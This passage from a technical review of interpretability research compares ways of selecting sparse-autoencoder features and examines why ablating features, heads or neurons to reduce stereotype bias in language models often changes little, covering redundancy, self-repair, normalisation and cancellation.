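Selection by activation compares a feature's activation on two kinds of text. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) use a question about who was not comfortable using a phone, a grandfather or his grandson. They record each feature's activation at the stereotyped answer and at the other answer, then keep the three features with the largest difference between the two for each social category, layer and type of activation.

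Selection by correlation uses a larger set of prompts. Shan and Mueller label each prompt 1 if it involves a given group and 0 otherwise, then rank features by how strongly their activations correlate with the label.

Selection by attribution uses the model's output as well. If $m$ is the measure of interest, such as a logit difference, the estimated effect of zeroing feature $i$ is

$$-f_i(x)\, v_i^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial x}.$$

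This applies the gradient estimate already described for edges to a feature. It has the same weakness where the gradient is flat, so Marks and colleagues average the gradient over ten points between the feature's activation and its replacement value. They found that the estimate without averaging underestimates effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream.

A feature can score highly on activation or correlation without affecting the output, because those scores depend only on when the feature is active. Its attribution score, however, is zero if it has no effect on later layers.

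### Features against neurons

Marks and colleagues compared circuits made of features with circuits made of neurons on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". They mean-ablated everything outside each circuit. Fewer than 100 feature nodes preserved most of Pythia-70M's performance, but it took around 1,500 neurons to preserve half of it.

The comparison somewhat favours features, because the feature circuits could also include error terms, each of which is a whole vector. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and also tested circuits without error terms. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the same activations that the SAEs decompose, so the hidden neurons of the MLP blocks might still do better.

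The evidence for factual recall is much less favourable. Chaudhary and Geiger tested whether SAEs separate a city's country from its continent. They used 40 cities that GPT-2 small could place correctly when given five worked examples. For a pair such as Toronto and Tokyo, they ran the model on both cities and copied selected features from the Tokyo run into the Toronto run. If the SAE separates the two facts, copying the "country" features should make the model place Toronto in Japan but still in North America.

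They trained a mask to select which features to swap, and did the same for neurons, here the 768 coordinates of the residual stream. For comparison, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the vector from labelled examples so that some of the new coordinates carry the country and others do not. The first two columns of numbers below give the percentage of successes after layer 1, and the other two give their average after layers 1 and 5.

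| Units swapped | Country changed | Continent preserved | Average, layer 1 | Average, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| DAS directions | 94 | 93 | 94 | 94 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 64 |
| Apollo SAE, first version | 84 | 24 | 54 | 44 |
| Apollo SAE, second version | 86 | 33 | 59 | 44 |

Only the OpenAI SAE matches the neurons, and none comes near DAS. Swapping continents while preserving countries gave almost the same averages.

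A method may average about 70 without separating the country from the continent. Replacing the whole vector would change the country every time and preserve the continent whenever both cities share one. If almost half of the pairs share a continent, this would score about 73. The neuron mask came close to replacing the whole vector when changing the country, swapping 89% of the coordinates, but it swapped only 12% to change the continent. The OpenAI SAE's mask swapped about 70% of the active features to change the country. Zeroing those features would probably make the model lose the continent too.

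DAS shows that separate directions for country and continent exist, so an SAE could in principle find them. However, the DAS score may be slightly too high because Chaudhary and Geiger split the data by pairs of cities. The same 40 cities can therefore appear in both training and test pairs, and DAS may have learned something specific to them.

It is also unclear how much of the SAEs' failure comes from missing error terms. The second Apollo SAE's reconstruction after layer 1 preserved only 1% of the model's knowledge, yet swapping its features changed the country 86% of the time. These numbers are hard to reconcile if the swaps also used the reconstruction alone.

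### Taking gender out of a classifier

Marks and colleagues used their feature circuits to remove a bias from a classifier built on Pythia-70M. The classifier labels the subject of a short biography as a professor or a nurse. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it could classify them correctly from gender alone.

SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) first uses attribution to find the features that most affect the classifier's accuracy, which numbered 67 here. A person then inspects the text on which each feature is most active and the words it promotes, and judges whether it is relevant to the task. The experimenters judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant, mostly because they concerned gender, and zeroed them. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data with those features still zeroed.

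They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A classifier that ignores gender should predict gender with only 50% accuracy.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features ablated, chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
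| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

All figures are percentages, and the last column gives each classifier's accuracy on the group where it did worst. SHIFT almost eliminated the dependence on gender without any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. Ablating 55 neurons reduced it much less, even though the experimenters had chosen the neurons using such examples. Ablating equal numbers of neurons and features is not a fair comparison, however, because the grammar task needed many more neurons than features to account for the same behaviour.

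Critics who repeated the experiment object that the task is too easy to show that SAEs are useful. They ablated only the 10 gender features in the SAE placed directly after the embedding, where the model has not yet combined a word with its neighbours, so a feature can respond only to particular tokens. Ablating these 10 gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% on the worst group, nearly as good as ablating all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

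The critics also tried a method with no SAE. They deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies, then trained a classifier on layer 1 of Pythia-70M. The classifier reached 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining.

This objection is convincing as a criticism of the test, but less so as a criticism of the method. The critics had to know that gender was the problem before they could delete gendered words, whereas SHIFT is meant to reveal unwanted signals that nobody has named in advance. In this task, though, a list of the most influential words would probably have revealed the gender signal too. The experiment shows only that ablating features can make a classifier ignore certain words. Removing a stereotype that the model infers from context, without any telltale word, would be a harder and more informative test.

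### Demographic features in Gemma-2

Shan and Mueller tested whether removing features can reduce a model's stereotypes about professions without stopping it from recognising the gender and race of names. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with public SAEs for the residual stream. Each prompt lists eight names or professions, and the model has to give a label after each one, such as "Male" or "Female".

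For each of 41 professions, they compared the distribution of labels $P$ with an even distribution $R$:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,R) = \sum_c P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{R(c)}.$$

This is zero if the model calls a profession male as often as female, and largest if the model always gives the same label. For names, they measured accuracy. They then selected 100 features per layer by attribution or by correlation and zeroed them at the last token of each name or profession. They also tried the features selected by both methods, and those selected only by attribution.

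In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing features selected by attribution lowered gender bias by 24.0% with features from the names task and by 23.6% with features from the professions task. Accuracy on the gender of names rose slightly in both cases. For race, the same method lowered bias by only 2.5% to 3.9%, and zeroing features selected by correlation on the names task raised it by 8.0%. Bias in the education labels rose by 1.7% to 2.66% with every choice of features.

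The small model correctly labelled the race of only 61.8% of names, so Shan and Mueller rely mainly on the 9-billion-parameter version. In that larger model, ablating features selected on the names task changed profession bias as follows:

| Features zeroed | Gender bias | Race bias |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by attribution | −6.1% | −34.2% |
| Selected by correlation | −4.4% | +23.6% |
| Selected by both | +0.3% | +96.0% |
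| Selected by attribution only | −7.0% | −32.4% |

Accuracy on names changed by at most two percentage points in these cases. Removing a different set of features, selected by correlation with the race labels of professions, reduced accuracy on the race of names from 94.9% to 81.1% and raised race bias by 11.1%, although the paper's main text describes this as a minimal improvement.

The reductions in gender bias look smaller when counted as changed answers. In Gemma-2-9B, the KL divergence fell by 0.59 for "cook" and by 0.54 each for "CEO" and "supervisor", while the scores for nearly all other professions stayed the same. Averaged over 41 professions, these three falls come to 0.041, almost all of the 0.042 reduction. The model labelled each profession up to eight times. Measured in bits, a change from eight identical labels to seven and one lowers the KL divergence by 0.54, and a change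 from seven identical labels to six and one lowers it by 0.59. Gemma-2-9B's 6.1% fall therefore probably comes from three changed labels out of about 328. If Gemma-2-2B started from a similar level of bias, its 24% fall would correspond to about a dozen changed labels.

The effect of ablation also depends on the prompt's wording. When Gemma-2-9B had to write the label before the word instead of after it, every ablation increased race bias and lowered accuracy on names. Gemma-2-2B never followed this format, so its 24% reduction comes from only one kind of prompt.

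Shan and Mueller also ran Winogender, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. On the 240 items that contradict a stereotype, ablating features selected by attribution raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6%, a substantial gain on more natural sentences. The other three selection methods reached between 78.3% and 78.9%, so the four methods differ by at most about three items. Shan and Mueller report no comparison with random features, so it is unclear whether the selection mattered.

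Education gave the opposite ranking. In Gemma-2-9B, zeroing features selected by attribution raised the measured bias by 75.5%, while zeroing those selected by correlation lowered it by 30.7%. "Bias" here means inaccuracy relative to the distribution of qualifications in US labour statistics. After the attribution-based ablation, the model answered "Bachelor" too often. For teachers, its answers went from 75% "Bachelor" and 25% "Master" to 100% "Bachelor". Removing features that influence an answer can leave the model with its most common answer, which may be more stereotyped than the one it gave before.

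### Features from good and bad circuits

In the studies so far, features came from a whole layer or a whole model. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, first find a circuit for one particular prompt and then look for features inside it. They score a circuit $C$ by

$$1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L(M) - L(C)}{L(M) - L(M')}\right|,\ 1\right),$$

where $L(M)$ is the full model's logit or probability difference on the prompt, $L(M')$ its value on a corrupted prompt, and $L(C)$ the circuit's value. Unlike the usual share of behaviour preserved, this score never exceeds 1, because it penalises a circuit for overshooting the full model as well as for falling short.

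Wu and Barez kept the 50 of Vig and colleagues' gender prompts on which GPT-2 small was most biased. On each, the probabilities of the two pronouns differed by more than 0.5. They generated nine paraphrases of each prompt and used edge attribution to find a circuit for each of the ten versions. For 32 prompts, the best of the ten circuits scored above 0.8. On these prompts, they zeroed the gender-related features found in the best circuit and, separately, those found in the worst.

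| Features from | Fall in logit gap | Fall in probability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best circuit | 0.810 | 0.063 |
| Worst circuit | 0.234 | 0.011 |

The best circuits did better despite apparently containing fewer gender features. Dividing the total falls by the average fall per feature suggests about 11 features in the best circuits and 17 in the worst. A circuit that reproduces the model's answer well therefore seems a better place to look for features that affect it.

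Still, most of the bias remained. The average probability gap started at 0.542, and ablating even the best features removed only about 12% of it. In a related test on 27 prompts with good circuits, the logit gap fell from 3.4 to about 2.5, which lowered the odds in favour of the stereotyped pronoun from roughly 31:1 to 12:1.

The features also do not match the circuits exactly, because Wu and Barez used SAEs trained on whole attention blocks. No public SAEs exist for single attention heads in GPT-2 small. A feature they assign to a head in the circuit might therefore belong partly to another head in the same layer. Prompts such as "The sister said that" would also be needed to check whether removing the features, which reduces bias, affects how the model handles factual gender.

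### The same procedure with four sets of SAEs

Different SAEs can split the same activations into different features, so the result of removing a stereotype feature could depend on who trained the SAE. Tumurchuluun and colleagues applied one procedure to four sets of SAEs for models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. They selected features by activation on one benchmark, then zeroed them one at a time and measured the change in bias on another benchmark, SHADES, in English, Spanish and Dutch, where a negative change means less bias.

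| SAEs | Model | Active features per token | Average change in bias | Ablations that lowered bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | −0.0553 | 62.5% |
| Gemma-Scope | Gemma-2-9B | about 158 | −0.0156 | 58.1% |
| Qwen-Multi | Qwen3-8B | about 26,893 | −0.0008 | 50.6% |
| Llama-Multi | Llama-3.1-8B | about 10,827 | +0.0002 | 43.4% |

Llama-Scope and Llama-Multi decompose the same model. For disability, ablating Llama-Scope features shifted that model towards the stereotype by 0.280 on average, while ablating Llama-Multi features had almost no average effect. This difference must come from the SAEs or from the features selected with them. Ablating Gemma-Scope features shifted Gemma-2-9B away from the stereotype by 0.090.

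The average effect is larger for the SAEs with fewer active features, possibly because each feature accounts for more of the activation. If only 50 features make up an activation, removing one changes it considerably. Llama-Multi is barely sparse. It uses more than 10,000 active features to describe a vector of 4,096 numbers, so removing one should hardly matter.

The other explanation is that the experiment may have discarded the error. Tumurchuluun and colleagues give the ablated activation as

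$$\hat a = \text{Dec}(\text{Enc}(a) \odot m_f),$$

where $\text{Enc}$ and $\text{Dec}$ are the SAE's encoder and decoder, and $m_f$ sets feature $f$ to zero. This formula does not add the error back. If the code follows it, every ablation also replaces the original activation with a reconstruction, and the measured change includes the effect of that replacement. An SAE with 50 active features will usually leave a larger error than one with thousands. A shift that comes from the error would also be similar for every feature in a category, which could produce the large average for disability. Running the model on the plain reconstruction and subtracting that result would separate the two effects.

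Few single ablations had clear effects. For Llama-Scope, 9.6% of the combinations of feature and bias type showed a statistically significant reduction, compared with 1.8% to 4.3% for the other SAEs. Chance alone would produce about 2.5% if the tests were two-sided at the usual 5% level.

Between 6% and 18% of the features in each set of SAEs had reasonably stable effects across the three languages, but none had stable effects across kinds of bias. The procedure therefore found no general "stereotype feature", at least in these SAEs.

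### Do selection scores predict what ablation does?

What a feature represents poorly predicts the effect of removing it. Of the 139 Llama-Scope features with written descriptions, 123 matched the social category for which Tumurchuluun and colleagues had selected them. For example, a feature selected for gender might be active on pronouns or words for relatives. Yet ablating such features lowered bias in some cases and raised it in others. A feature's layer did not predict whether ablating it would raise or lower bias, and the similarity between the feature's direction and a word's vector was not a useful predictor either.

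They found a similar gap for whole layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe best distinguished stereotyped from factual answers at layer 15 of 32, but the estimated influence on the output peaked at the last layer. Across the three models, the two peaks were 36% to 53% of the model's depth apart. Some gap is unavoidable because the last layer's residual stream determines the logits directly, so replacing it replaces the answer. The gap is therefore weak evidence about where a model forms a stereotype, but it is a reason not to choose a layer for ablation by probe accuracy.

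*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why activations alone cannot show how removing a feature would change a model's output. Suppose two features, $A$ and $B$, are equally active on every prompt in a dataset, and the output always equals their shared activation. The model might compute $f_A$, $f_B$ or $3f_A - 2f_B$, which are all equal on this dataset. Zeroing $B$ would leave the output unchanged in the first case, remove it in the second and triple it in the third. Any statistic computed from the activations and outputs would be the same in all three cases, so it cannot generally establish even the sign of an ablation's effect.

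Gradients can, because they measure how the output responds to changes that never occur in the data. The average first-order effect of an intervention that changes the activations $H$ by $\Delta(H)$ is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right],$$

where $F$ is the output. For zero ablation, $\Delta$ subtracts the feature's contribution at every token, so this is the attribution score again. Guo, Li and Chen compare it with $\rho$, the change one would predict from a linear probe that relates the output to the feature's activation, and they show that the gap between $\rho$ and $\alpha$ has exactly three sources:

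- The probe fits one slope across many prompts, which may differ from the model's sensitivity on a given prompt.
- The feature's activation varies together with other activations, or with the same feature at other tokens, and the probe's prediction reflects these while the ablation may not change them in the same way.
- Ablation removes more on prompts where the feature is more active, and the model may be more or less sensitive on just those prompts.

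They tested this on eleven tasks, using four combinations of model and SAE from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. When ablating a single feature changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, while the probe did so in only 17% to 35%, which is worse than guessing. This may be partly because the probe uses only the last token. If a feature is active earlier but not there, the probe predicts no change, which counts as an error because all of these ablations changed the output.

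In one example from Guo, Li and Chen, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical score ranked one feature first of 39, but zeroing it barely changed the probability. Zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, even though it changed the activations only a quarter as much as zeroing the first. The gradient roughly predicted both results. They picked the example after seeing the data, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

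Attribution predicts the effects of ablation better than correlation does, partly because attribution is itself an estimate of those effects. The experiment shows that the estimate holds up for real ablations of single features, which are much larger changes than the tiny steps a gradient describes. Features chosen by attribution also had larger average effects on new prompts than those chosen by correlation or by probes.

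However, a large effect may not be the desired one. The feature ranked 23rd for "Turkish" was suppressing the correct answer. Shan and Mueller ranked features by the absolute size of their attribution to whichever label the model predicted, so their top 100 could include both features that supported a stereotyped label and features that opposed it. This may be why the same method lowered gender and race bias but raised the measured bias for education. To reduce a bias, an experimenter could instead compute each feature's attribution to the bias measure itself and ablate only the features whose removal should lower it.

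## Why removing a located component often changes little

Many of the ablations described so far barely changed the model's behaviour, and some, such as D'Souza's removals of single units, had effects close to zero. The removed component may not matter, or the model may use it in an ordinary run but behave almost the same without it. Other components may have written the same information, the token embeddings may already contain it, later layers may compensate for the loss, or layer normalisation may scale up whatever remains.

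### Two components that can each supply the answer

Suppose a model prefers "Paris" to "Rome" by a logit difference of 4. Components A and B each pass on the information that the country is France, and a later component promotes "Paris" at full strength if it receives this from either of them. Ablating only one changes nothing because the other still supplies the information, so an experimenter who ablates one component at a time will conclude that neither matters. Ablating both reduces the difference to 0.

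Now suppose A supplies the country, B supplies the fact that the prompt asks for a capital, and the later component needs both. Ablating either one reduces the difference to 0, and ablating both reduces it no further. When ablated one at a time, A and B therefore each appear responsible for the whole effect.

The interaction between the components distinguishes these cases. If $\Delta(S)$ is the fall in the logit difference when the experimenter ablates the set $S$, the interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

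$$I(A,B) = \Delta(\{A,B\}) - \Delta(\{A\}) - \Delta(\{B\}).$$

| Arrangement | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both | Interaction | Restore A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 4 | +4 | 4 |
| Both are required | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Contributions add up | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The last column gives the gain from restoring A after ablating both. Chen, Zhu and colleagues call the three arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They point out that removing edges from an intact run reveals AND gates but can miss OR gates, while restoring edges in a corrupted run does the opposite.

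This is one reason causal tracing and ablation can give different results for the same component. Causal tracing measures the effect of restoring a component, so it would attribute all 4 points in the first row to A, even though ablating A has no effect there. A strong causal tracing result therefore doesn't imply that ablating the component will damage the model's recall of the fact.

Chen and colleagues searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small both by removing edges and by restoring them. They classed edges found only by removal as AND, edges found only by restoration as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER. They then removed one or two edges leading into the same receiver. Removing one OR edge barely changed the output. Removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two. Removing two ADDER edges did clearly more damage than removing one. The classification partly guarantees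 these results, since an edge not found by removal is likely to have a small effect when removed alone.

The residual stream is a sum, so when two heads both write "Paris" directly into the logits, each adds its own amount to the logit difference, and ablating one lowers the difference by that amount. Either head is dispensable, as in an OR gate, only if their combined effect levels off, for example because a later component responds no more strongly to two copies than to one.

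Ablation can also seem to change little because the measure levels off, as accuracy can. Suppose components A and B each add 2.5 to the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", and the rest of the model subtracts 1, for a total of 4. Ablating either one leaves 1.5, so "Paris" still wins. Ablating both leaves −1, so "Rome" wins. A and B therefore look like an OR gate when measured by accuracy, even though their effects on the logit difference simply add, with zero interaction.

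### Copies in the same vector

The embedding of "France" enters the residual stream before any component acts and stays in the sum. If an MLP block at that position only repeats what the embedding contains, ablating the block removes little information. The embedding cannot replace a head that carries the information to the end of the prompt, but a different head might read the embedding and carry the information instead. D'Souza's selected units may have been repeating information already in the embedding.

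Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, measured redundancy within one vector. They studied SAE features that each respond to a single vocabulary item and its variants, so what each one represents is fairly clear. In GPT-2 small, 91% of these features are in layer 0. Their directions are close to the embedding of the token they respond to, with an average cosine similarity of 0.67, compared with 0.39 for other features.

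They zero-ablated one feature at a time and multiplied the resulting vector by the unembedding matrix to find the token's new rank. They counted the token as recovered if its average rank was no worse than twice its original rank or no worse than fifth, whichever was more lenient.

| Model | SAEs | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (one layer) | res-jb | 26.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 90.8% |
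| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 68.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 95.5% |

"Recovery" is a misleading name, because Cho and colleagues measure it at the layer where they remove the feature, before any later layer can respond. The token keeps its rank because the rest of the vector still points towards it, so the results are evidence of redundancy, not of self-repair. The remaining copy of the information need not be the embedding, because these SAEs decompose the whole residual stream and subtracting a feature can also remove part of what the embedding contributed. Ablating a head or an MLP block cannot do this.

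A high recovery rate can also mean that the feature contributed little, or that rank is too coarse to show the effect of removing it. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing one of these features changed the token's final logit by more than 0.1 in 69.7% of cases, even though nearly all the tokens kept their rank.

Cho and colleagues attribute much of the variation to how the SAEs were trained. The two LlamaScope rows come only from Llama-based models, so their high rates could also be due to the model. Gemma-3-1B allows a cleaner comparison because the model is held fixed, and the rate still differs by 22 points between two sets of SAEs. So whether a feature looks redundant depends partly on how the SAE divides up the vector.

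### Later layers that compensate

Self-repair means that later components change their output in response to an ablation. To measure it, an experimenter ablates a head twice. In one run, later components keep their original outputs, which gives the head's direct effect on the logits. In the other, they recompute their outputs, which gives the total effect. If the logit difference falls by 2.0 in the first run and by 0.5 in the second, later components have made up for 1.5 of the drop.

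Researchers first saw other components compensate for a removed one in small circuits, when Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported a similar effect for factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, and called it the Hydra effect. When they ablated one attention layer, a later layer contributed more to the answer. They also found late MLP layers that lower the score of the most probable token. Such a layer can compensate for an ablation by lowering that score less.

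Dropout, a training method that switches off random units and so encourages backups to form, cannot explain this self-repair, because the model was trained without it. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several model families, using ordinary text rather than a single task. They found self-repair in every family, but it was incomplete and varied between prompts, sometimes more than making up for the loss. They traced part of it to the final layer normalisation and part to small sets of neurons that stopped suppressing the answer.

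In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, Cho and colleagues found that removing a single-token feature lowered the token's final logit by an average of 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. This difference is compatible with self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the early removals, but early features may also just have less direct influence on the logits. Freezing the later layers would show which explanation is right.

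### Rescaling by layer normalisation

Layer normalisation divides the final vector $x$ by its spread $s(x)$, the standard deviation of its entries. Constant terms aside,

$$\text{logit difference} = \frac{d \cdot x}{s(x)},$$

where $d$ is the direction that separates "Paris" from "Rome". Ablating a component often makes the vector smaller, so the model divides what remains by a smaller number. Suppose a head contributes 2 to the difference, everything else contributes 6, and $s$ is 1, for a total of 8. If ablating the head reduces $s$ to 0.9, the new difference is 6/0.9, or about 6.7. The fall is 1.3 instead of 2, although no other component has changed its output.

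This last rescaling multiplies all logit differences by the same factor, so it cannot change which token has the highest logit. It can explain why a logit difference fell less than expected, but not why the model kept giving the right answer. Normalisation earlier in the network can have more complicated effects, because nonlinear components follow it.

Some models, such as Gemma-3, also normalise the combined output of a layer's heads before adding it to the residual stream, so ablating one head can scale up the others. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), Senthil Kumar avoids this by computing the scale from the complete sum of head outputs and applying it to each head separately.

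### Measurements that separate the causes

| Explanation | Measurement | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Another component wrote the same information | Ablate both components | The joint effect exceeds the sum of the single effects, and ablating one leaves the other's own output unchanged |
| The embedding already contains it | Ablate the component together with the edges from the embedding to later components | The joint effect exceeds the sum of the two separate effects |
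| Later layers compensate | Keep later components at their original outputs | The effect of the ablation grows |
| Normalisation rescales the rest | Keep the original scale $s$ | The effect of the ablation grows |
| The component contributes little | Carry out all of the above, and also restore the component alone in a corrupted run | The effect stays small throughout |

These explanations can be true at the same time. A backup head and a permanent copy both produce a positive interaction, so the first row also includes a check for whether the other component's output changes.

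Testing all combinations is impossible in practice. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, which is few enough to test, but about 528 million pairs of edges.

### Circuits whose edges matter mostly as a group

Senthil Kumar made joint tests feasible by training models to use fewer edges for one behaviour, a procedure he calls circuit condensation. Each round ranks the edges with a variant of EAP-IG and replaces activations on the lowest-ranked edges with activations from a matched prompt. It then trains a low-rank adapter, a small addition to the model's weights, to reproduce the original output through the remaining edges. He kept a round only if task accuracy stayed within 5 points of the full model's and perplexity on other text rose by no more than 5%.

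He applied this to IOI, subject-verb agreement, repeated sequences and Python documentation in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. The results show how a circuit's effect can depend on its edges in combination, though none of these tasks tests facts or social bias. The final circuits had 3 to 1,976 edges and were on average 8.1 times smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unmodified models.

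Removing a whole condensed circuit destroyed the behaviour, while removing the same number of random edges usually did little.

| Task | Intact accuracy | Circuit removed | Random edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 99% | 52% | 98% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 74% | 22% | 62% |
| Repeated sequences | 100% | 0% | 96% |
| Python documentation | 100% | 0% | 97% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on IOI, so removing the circuit eliminated almost all of that ability. Yet few edges mattered individually. In the median circuit, only 2.5% to 15% of edges, depending on the task, lowered accuracy by at least 5 points when removed alone. The median share was 0% in circuits of similar accuracy from the unmodified models and 100% in condensed circuits of eight edges or fewer.

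The 0% figure could arise even if some of these edges had no backups, because a circuit with hundreds of edges can divide a behaviour into contributions too small to pass the threshold. Senthil Kumar also measured accuracy on only 96 prompts in the single-edge tests, so an edge had to change at least five answers to count.

Tests of combinations give more direct evidence. Senthil Kumar tried every subset of edges in 19 condensed circuits with 13 edges or fewer. Eleven had no smaller subset that still worked, seven had only one to three edges more than they needed, and one had 12 edges when 3 were enough. He also removed pairs of edges in 48 runs, and every circuit contained pairs that interacted. A typical edge interacted with about seven others. Interactions can be positive or negative, so we can't tell from this number alone how much redundancy the circuits contained.

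Condensation changes the weights, so these results describe the adapted models. In GPT-2 small, condensation kept all three main name mover heads for indirect object identification (IOI) but dropped three of the eight backup heads. Senthil Kumar suggests that a ranking computed while the main heads are working may place the backups low.

### Interactions in gender bias

*Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured pairwise interactions for gender bias in GPT-2 small, using the same kind of swap and the same ratio-based effect as Vig and colleagues.

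Interactions between pairs of heads in layers 6, 8 and 9 ranged from about −0.0004 to 0.005. These are small compared with the effect of about 0.11 from swapping the best 10% of all heads on the same dataset, so the paired heads acted almost independently. This agrees with what Vig and colleagues found for heads.

For pairs of whole MLP blocks on the profession prompts, the interaction ranged from about −37 to +11. These numbers are easy to misread because independent effects multiply in this measure. Two independent swaps that each raise the ratio can therefore show a positive interaction.

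A negative interaction between two swaps that both raise the ratio cannot arise this way. It would suggest that the second swap adds less when combined with the first than it does alone. But Yan and colleagues define their grid over all pairs of indices, including each block paired with itself. For those pairs, the formula gives the negative of the block's own effect, so the −37 may not describe two different blocks.

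### Removing more and more features

An experimenter can also look for redundancy by removing more and more components. If the group contains backups, the first few removals should do little and later ones much more, whereas components that contribute independently should each have an effect from the start.

The hobbyist who found that zero and mean ablation disagreed about heads in Gemma-2-2B also measured such a curve. He ranked the features of his layer 12 SAE by how much more active they were on repeated sequences than on control text, then removed the top ones. Before he removed any, the model continued about 58% of the sequences correctly.

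| Features removed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Top 5 | 2.6 points |
| Top 10 | 4.7 points |
| Top 25 | 8.9 points |
| Top 50 | 10.1 points |
| 50 random features | under 1 point |

The curve flattens as more features are removed. The first five account for about 0.5 points each, and the last 25 for about 0.05 each. This looks like many small contributions, with no sign that any of the other 45 is a strong backup for the top five. But the model kept about 48 of its 58 points, so most of the ability depends on something outside this set, which may include backups. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since removing the top 50 features with two retrained SAEs lowered accuracy by 18.8 and 12.2 points.

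### Was it the wrong component?

A simpler explanation for a small effect is that the experimenter chose the wrong component. Redundancy could explain any failed ablation, so it needs separate evidence, such as a joint ablation whose effect exceeds the sum of the effects of removing each component alone.

Yan and colleagues show how much the choice of neurons can matter by comparing those with the largest individual effects to a set chosen jointly. To choose this set, they give each neuron a weight between 0 and 1 that mixes its original activation with the replacement. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together to maximise the effect, while a penalty pushes them towards 0 or 1. The table gives the effects in GPT-2 small for gender bias after professions and for 200 factual prompts.

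| Share of neurons, at most | Bias, best single neurons | Bias, joint choice | Facts, best single neurons | Facts, joint choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 30 | 48 | 27 | 756 |
| 5% | 85 | 146 | 66 | 1,790 |
| 10% | 127 | 1,320 | 108 | 8,376 |
| 15% | 141 | 8,655 | 197 | 21,156 |

Choosing attention heads jointly, instead of ranking them by their individual effects, hardly helped. With 10% of GPT-2 small's heads, it raised the effect on one gender-bias dataset from 0.108 to 0.109. Ranking by individual effects therefore seems adequate for heads but can select a poor set of neurons.

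The gap for neurons is smaller on a logarithmic scale, where bias effects of 141 and 8,655 correspond to changes of about 5.0 and 9.1 in the logit difference. Choosing neurons jointly also pushes the model far beyond its normal behaviour. Vig and colleagues found an effect of only about 112 when they replaced the entire state at the profession word. Yan and colleagues estimate that roughly half of the neurons counteract the change, and their method can leave these out. It finds neurons that can change the output greatly, which are not necessarily the ones that produce the bias in an ordinary run.

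D'Souza zeroed about 400 units together, so copies within that group cannot explain the small effect. Copies elsewhere in the model could still explain it, as could the mismatch between what his probe and StereoSet measure. Restoring only those 400 units in a run with the stereotype's trigger word replaced would help decide between these explanations. If the preference came back, the units would be carrying it and the model would have copies elsewhere.

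## Why a finer intervention can change or reverse the result

An ablation measures the net effect of everything it removes. If a component has parts that push the answer in opposite directions, removing the whole component may change little even though each part matters.

Suppose that after "The nurse said that", a model's logit for "she" is 1.0 higher than its logit for "he". One head adds 0.9 to this difference through one feature and subtracts 0.7 through another. The rest of the model adds 0.8.

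| Removed | Logit difference afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | |
| The whole head | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| The first feature | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| The second feature | 1.7 | +0.7 |

Removing the whole head and removing each feature separately give different results, all of them correct. An experimenter who removes the head will conclude that it accounts for 20% of the bias. Removing only the first feature eliminates 90% of the bias, and removing only the second increases it by 70%.

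Cancellation is easy to confuse with redundancy because both can make an ablation look harmless. With cancellation, removing one part has a large effect and removing several together has little effect, while redundancy produces the opposite pattern.

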